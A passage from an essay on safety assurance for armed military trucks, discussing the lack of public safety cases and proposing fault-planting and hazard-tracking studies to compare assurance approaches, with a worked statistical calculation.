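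No safety case for any of these vehicles appears to be public. Armed forces have good reason to keep such documents secret, because a list of the conditions under which a missile truck fails would help an enemy. The Marines and the Air Force may therefore have much better evidence than outsiders can see. The public evidence comes largely from suppliers and the services that chose them, which are more likely to announce a successful flight than a hazard found late.

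Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison between separate assurance and assurance of the whole vehicle either. One way to run it would be to plant known faults in an armed truck and give the truck to two teams. One team would examine everything, and the other would reuse the old driving evidence and examine only the weapon and the connections. Suppose that there are 40 faults, and that the teams find 36 and 32 of them. The difference is 10 percentage points, but its standard error, treating the two results as independent, is

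√(0.9 × 0.1/40 + 0.8 × 0.2/40) ≈ 0.08,

or 8 points, so chance alone could easily explain it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the experiment would need about 200 faults for each team. It would also need faults of the kind that nobody expects, which are hard to plant on purpose.

A cheaper study could use records the Marines should be creating anyway. As Block I replaces the first launchers and Block 2 follows, engineers could note for each hazard whether they found it by analysing one part, by analysing the whole truck, in integration tests or after an incident in service. If engineers kept finding hazards in integration tests and incidents that the analyses had missed, the Marines would know they were reusing too much old evidence. If engineers found very few such hazards despite a thorough search, the Marines could justify shorter tests for the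 next payload.
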